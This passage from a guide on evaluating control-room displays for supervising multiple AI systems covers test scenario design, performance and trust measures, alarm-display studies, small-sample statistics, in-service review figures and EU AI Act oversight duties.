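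| Faulty indicator, sound AI | A labelling error marks right outputs as wrong, so recent accuracy appears to drop to 70% | Check recent cases, keep the system running and report the indicator |
| Alarm flood | The shared data feed fails, and later System 12 develops a separate fault | Hold all results, and keep System 12 stopped after the feed is repaired |

The test should include the faulty indicator, because without it an operator who stopped a system at every alarm would get a perfect score. The second fault in the alarm flood should come late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes simulator studies from 1985 in which operators detected 81% of events that came early in a scenario but only 51% of those that came late.

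Each scenario needs two versions in which different systems fail, because people remember solutions. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, had one participant resolve simulated power-grid problems with and without an AI adviser. The participant took 591 seconds to solve one easy problem the first time and 194 seconds the second, both without the adviser. On the third run, with the adviser, the participant entered the remembered solution at once. Anyone who compared only the first and third runs would have credited the adviser with a large improvement.

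How much operators practice with the new display also affects the comparison. EPRI's operators had only about an hour on the new screens, while operators in the nuclear regulator's experiment had eight hours of teaching and then at least two days of simulator practice.

### What each measure misses

No single measure is enough to judge a display:

| Measure | How to record it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
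| Time to detect | From the start of the fault until the operator names the right system | Faults that the operator never detects |
| Correct interventions | Share of faults where the operator takes the right action in time | Whether the operator understood the fault or guessed |
| Incorrect interventions | Sound systems stopped, or good results held, per hour | Rare mistakes, unless the trial includes many hours of normal running |
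| Situation awareness | Questions about the present state and what will happen next | Facts the operator doesn't remember but could find in seconds |
| Workload | Ratings, or physical measures such as heartbeat | How close the operator is to being overloaded |
| Trust | Ratings for each AI system | Whether the trust is deserved |

Average detection time can favour the worse display because it leaves out faults that operators never notice. Suppose operators using the new display find an obvious fault in two minutes and a subtle one in ten, an average of six minutes. With the old display, they find the obvious fault in three minutes and miss the subtle one. The old display's average is three minutes, so it looks twice as fast. To avoid this, the site can also report the share of faults that operators detected in time to prevent harm.

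To measure situation awareness, the nuclear researchers stopped each scenario three times and blanked the screens. For three minutes, the operators answered short questions about what had just happened, what was happening and what would happen next. In the AI example, a question might be "Which systems' results are on hold?" The questions can change behaviour, since an operator who has just been asked about held results will probably watch them more closely. Running some trials without pauses would show how much this matters.

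Researchers commonly measure workload with NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. Wenskovitch and colleagues also measured heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental work increases. In three of the six problems they could analyse, all the heartbeat measures suggested a higher workload with the AI adviser, but the participant's own ratings barely differed overall. These results come from one person, so they aren't enough to tell which method is right.

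The power-grid method combines heartbeat recordings, performance logs, questionnaires and interviews. The performance measures include how much the operator changed the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits afterwards. A hospital could similarly count the good results an operator held back and the wrong ones that still went out. Wenskovitch and colleagues tried the method on only one person, so their study is better evidence of how to run such a trial than of whether AI advice helps grid operators.

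A trust score is useful only when compared with the system's reliability. The site could ask operators to estimate the chance that each system's next output will be right, and should then compare each estimate with that system's own record. An average across systems can hide what Lee and See call low resolution, where an operator trusts good and bad systems almost equally.

### The nuclear regulator's alarm experiment

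The experiment for the US nuclear regulator, which we met in connection with alarm floods, is a good test of whether operators' opinions can replace performance measures. The six crews were 12 professional operators from a Finnish power station, working on a full simulator in Norway. The researchers varied three things:

- **The display.** One design showed about 1,400 alarms on tiles in fixed positions, usually one or two alarms to a tile. A mixed design kept tiles for the key alarms and added a message list. A third showed important alarms on diagrams of the plant, also with a list.
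- **The amount of filtering.** The software removed no alarms, about half of them (nuisance alarms) or about three-quarters (nuisance and redundant alarms).
- **What happened to the removed alarms.** The software either hid them until an operator asked for them or moved them to a separate low-priority list.

Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight. Each crew used each combination in one simple scenario, such as a turbine trip, and one complex scenario, such as a small loss of coolant. There were 96 trials in all.

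Every crew detected and handled every disturbance. The researchers measured the condition of the plant by comparing five readings in each scenario with their ideal values. The alarm design made no significant difference to this measure in any comparison.

An expert also scored the operators' actions against a list of what they should do, and here the better display depended on the scenario. The table shows average scores, where higher is better:

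| Display | Simple scenarios | Complex scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles only | 88 | 70 |
| Tiles and message list | 75 | 73 |

A site that tested only simple faults would have chosen the tiles, but would have lost their advantage in a serious upset. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the researchers counted results as significant at p < 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05, and ran so many tests that some differences would arise by chance.

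The operators' preferences were much clearer. All 12 ranked the unfiltered alarms last, and ten ranked the heaviest filtering first. Ten preferred hidden alarms to a low-priority list, and eight preferred the mixed display.

The researchers suggest that performance varied so little because all the designs were good and operators could get the same information elsewhere. When the message list filled up, some operators stopped using it and relied on the tiles. One stopped using the alarm system altogether once he had recognised the disturbance. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could also have been too small, with six crews, to detect a moderate difference. It doesn't show that alarm design is unimportant, because the researchers deliberately left out bad designs.

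Operators preferred hidden alarms, but hiding alarms may have a drawback. With hidden alarms, operators answered the awareness questions better early in a scenario but worse late in it. This is a reason to include late questions in a trial, but because no other measure showed a matching problem, it doesn't justify abandoning hidden alarms.

### Why opinions can't replace performance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also describes a 1988 study in which three operators favored alarm filtering but performed no better with it. In other tests from that period, nine crews used a system that sorted alarms by priority. They were no faster at identifying the first fault but found a second one sooner in three of four scenarios. A questionnaire about which display people like can't detect this specific benefit.

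People also can't report a mistake they don't know they made. In the power-grid study, the participant gave their own performance the highest possible rating on every problem. Yet on one problem, they found a complete solution in practice mode but left out a step on the main console, confident that a single action would be enough, and the grid remained outside its limits.

Low trust can be misleading too. On another grid problem, the participant made smaller changes to the grid with the AI adviser than without it, but trusted it less than the written procedures. The run with the adviser came first, so practice can't explain the smaller changes. That run also took longer, 630 seconds compared with 417. On four of the seven problems, the participant made larger changes with the adviser. A single trust score would not have shown these mixed results.

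Asking operators for their opinions is still the quickest way to learn why a display is hard to use. The grid participant pointed out that the adviser identified locations by number, while operators know them by name. The nuclear operators noticed that the alarms on the plant diagrams didn't show whether a value was too high or too low. Performance scores alone would not have revealed the cause of either problem, and engineers can fix both in an afternoon.

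### What 27 detections out of 30 can show

The four scenarios contain three AI or data failures: the scan reader, the shared feed and System 12. Ten operators therefore face 30 failures with each display. Suppose they detect 27 with the new one, or 90%. The Wilson interval, which we used earlier for recent accuracy, gives the range of detection rates compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

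(0.90 + 1.96² ÷ 60 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 30 + 1.96² ÷ 3,600)) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 30) = 0.74 to 0.97

In the long run, the operators might detect almost every failure, or might miss one in four. The calculation is also valid only if the 30 results are independent, and they aren't, because each operator contributes three. An operator who misunderstands the overview may miss all three failures for the same reason.

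Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample size:

effective sample = number of results ÷ (1 + (results per person − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between one person's results is 0.5, the 30 results carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 66% and 98%. If each operator either detected everything or missed everything, there would be only ten independent results, and the interval would run from 60% to 98%. Extra trials with the same operators therefore can't make up for testing too few operators.

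Comparing two displays takes even more data. A site would need about 200 independent failures with each display to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% rate. Having each operator use both displays can reduce that number, but a single control room is still unlikely to run enough trials.

A small trial is much better at finding common design faults than rare ones. If a misleading symbol would confuse 30% of operators, the chance that it will confuse at least one of ten is 97%. If it would confuse only 5%, the chance is 40%. The site should therefore examine each miss, even when the overall score looks good.

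In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested warnings with and without explanations on three press-line operators. The paper reports more balanced trust and better awareness with explanations, but it gives no scores, response times or statistical tests. Both versions used the same four faults, so the operators may have remembered them. Designers could take ideas from this study, but it is too weak to count as evidence that explanations work.

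Even a large trial will probably make operators look more alert than they are in normal work. During a trial, they know someone is watching, expect something to fail, and face three failures in a few hours instead of two in a 12-hour shift. The site therefore has to keep measuring their alertness after the display goes into service.

### Warning signs in the control system's records

A control system already records alarms, button presses and changed settings, so engineers can study how operators behave without fitting them with sensors. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used such records from the simulated formaldehyde plant to predict whether a participant would handle a fault correctly. The analysis covered 87 participants, who each faced three faults.

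The best model was a Bayesian network, which estimates the probability of failure from several related measures. It was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted success. The network predicted 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were correct.

The strongest predictor was the number of alarms, followed by which of the three faults the person faced. But the number of alarms partly reflects the failure itself, because in the hardest scenario a participant failed if the reactor reached its very high temperature alarm, so every failure there added at least one alarm. Both the network and a simpler regression model also used totals for the whole scenario, so we can't judge from their accuracy how early they could warn a supervisor.

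Reaction speed didn't help either model predict failure, which is another reason not to judge operators by how fast they respond. The number of alarms operators acknowledged was hard to interpret. In the hardest scenario, people with alarm priorities acknowledged more alarms than those without and made fewer errors. People who also had AI advice acknowledged more alarms than a similar group without it, but their error rate was not significantly different.

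The two models gave different answers about which support worked best in that scenario. The network predicted the highest chance of success, 52%, for people with alarm priorities and paper procedures, and 31% for those with AI advice. The regression predicted the highest chance for the AI group, at 45%, and 38% for the paper group. It treated the four groups as steps on a single scale, so it was poorly suited to detecting that a middle group did best. One model of this kind is not a sufficient basis for choosing a site's display or judging an individual operator.

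### Review in service

Once the display is in use, the site can track five figures from its records. One of them, the alarm rate, has published targets, and the site needs to set its own for the other four.

| Figure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | New alarms per operator per ten minutes, both average and peak | It falls if someone turns alarms off |
| Share of alarms that needed action | Alarms that required a response ÷ all alarms | It depends on what operators record afterwards |
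| Standing alarms | Alarms that have stayed on since the previous shift | Hiding them lowers the count without fixing anything |
| Unanswered alarms | Alarms with no suitable action in the time available | Pressing "acknowledge" can look like an answer |
| Overrides that proved right | Correct overrides ÷ overrides that someone rechecked | It leaves out wrong outputs that people accepted |

Engineers should calculate the alarm figures for each indicator as well as for the whole site. In the invented example, the 40 reviewed indicators raise about 27 alarms in a week of 14 shifts. If one indicator goes wrong and adds ten false alarms a shift, it produces 140 a week, or 84% of the total. It would appear at the top of a weekly list of the most frequent alarms.

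The four alarm figures cannot reveal a fault that raised no alarm. When a wrong output causes harm, someone has to ask which indicator should have shown the problem and whether that indicator had an alarm. Rechecking a random sample of outputs finds some of these faults before they cause harm.

Overrides need the same kind of sample. Suppose that in one month operators review 4,000 outputs. They override 200 and accept 3,800. Later checks show that 150 of the overrides were right. An engineer also rechecks 200 of the accepted outputs at random and finds four wrong, or 2%. Then:

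3,800 × 0.02 = 76 wrong outputs accepted

150 ÷ (150 + 76) = 0.66, the share of wrong outputs that operators caught

Three-quarters of the overrides were right, but the operators accepted about a third of the wrong outputs. The second figure is rough because four errors in 200 rechecked outputs are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.8% to 5%. The operators may have caught between 44% and 83% of the wrong outputs. The site could narrow that range by rechecking more accepted outputs.

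One named person should be responsible for alarm limits, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Operators can still hide a repeating alarm for a limited time, but only these two people can change its limit. For each change, they should record the old and new values, the reason, the result of testing the new limit on stored data, and a date to check whether it worked. Without these rules, an operator might loosen a limit during a busy night, and the next shift would rely on an alarm that no longer works as they expect. The nuclear operators worried similarly that if people could choose the level of filtering during a shift, a colleague might misread the plant's condition.

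A model update, a new data feed or an additional AI system should trigger a new review. Engineers can first test the existing limits on stored data, then repeat the affected scenarios with a few operators.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include certain safety components in electricity and water supply and many AI products that already need safety approval. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

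Article 14 lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column suggests how the display in the invented example could help:

| Article 14 | Possible feature of the display |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults | Normal ranges, track records and alarms |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on AI too much | Marked practice cases in which the AI is wrong |
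| Interpret the output correctly | The supporting evidence beside each output |
| Decide not to use an output, or override or reverse it | Controls to hold results and recall those already sent |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control that confirms when results have stopped |

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the systems and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

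These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. As a medical device, the scan reader would probably fall under the later date. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities face stricter rules.

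Article 14 does not limit the alarm rate or the number of AI systems one person may oversee. Even if each of the 20 suppliers provided a clear screen and a working stop button, the operator might not be able to tell which system to stop during an alarm flood. Only a trial with all 20 systems on the operator's display would reveal that problem.
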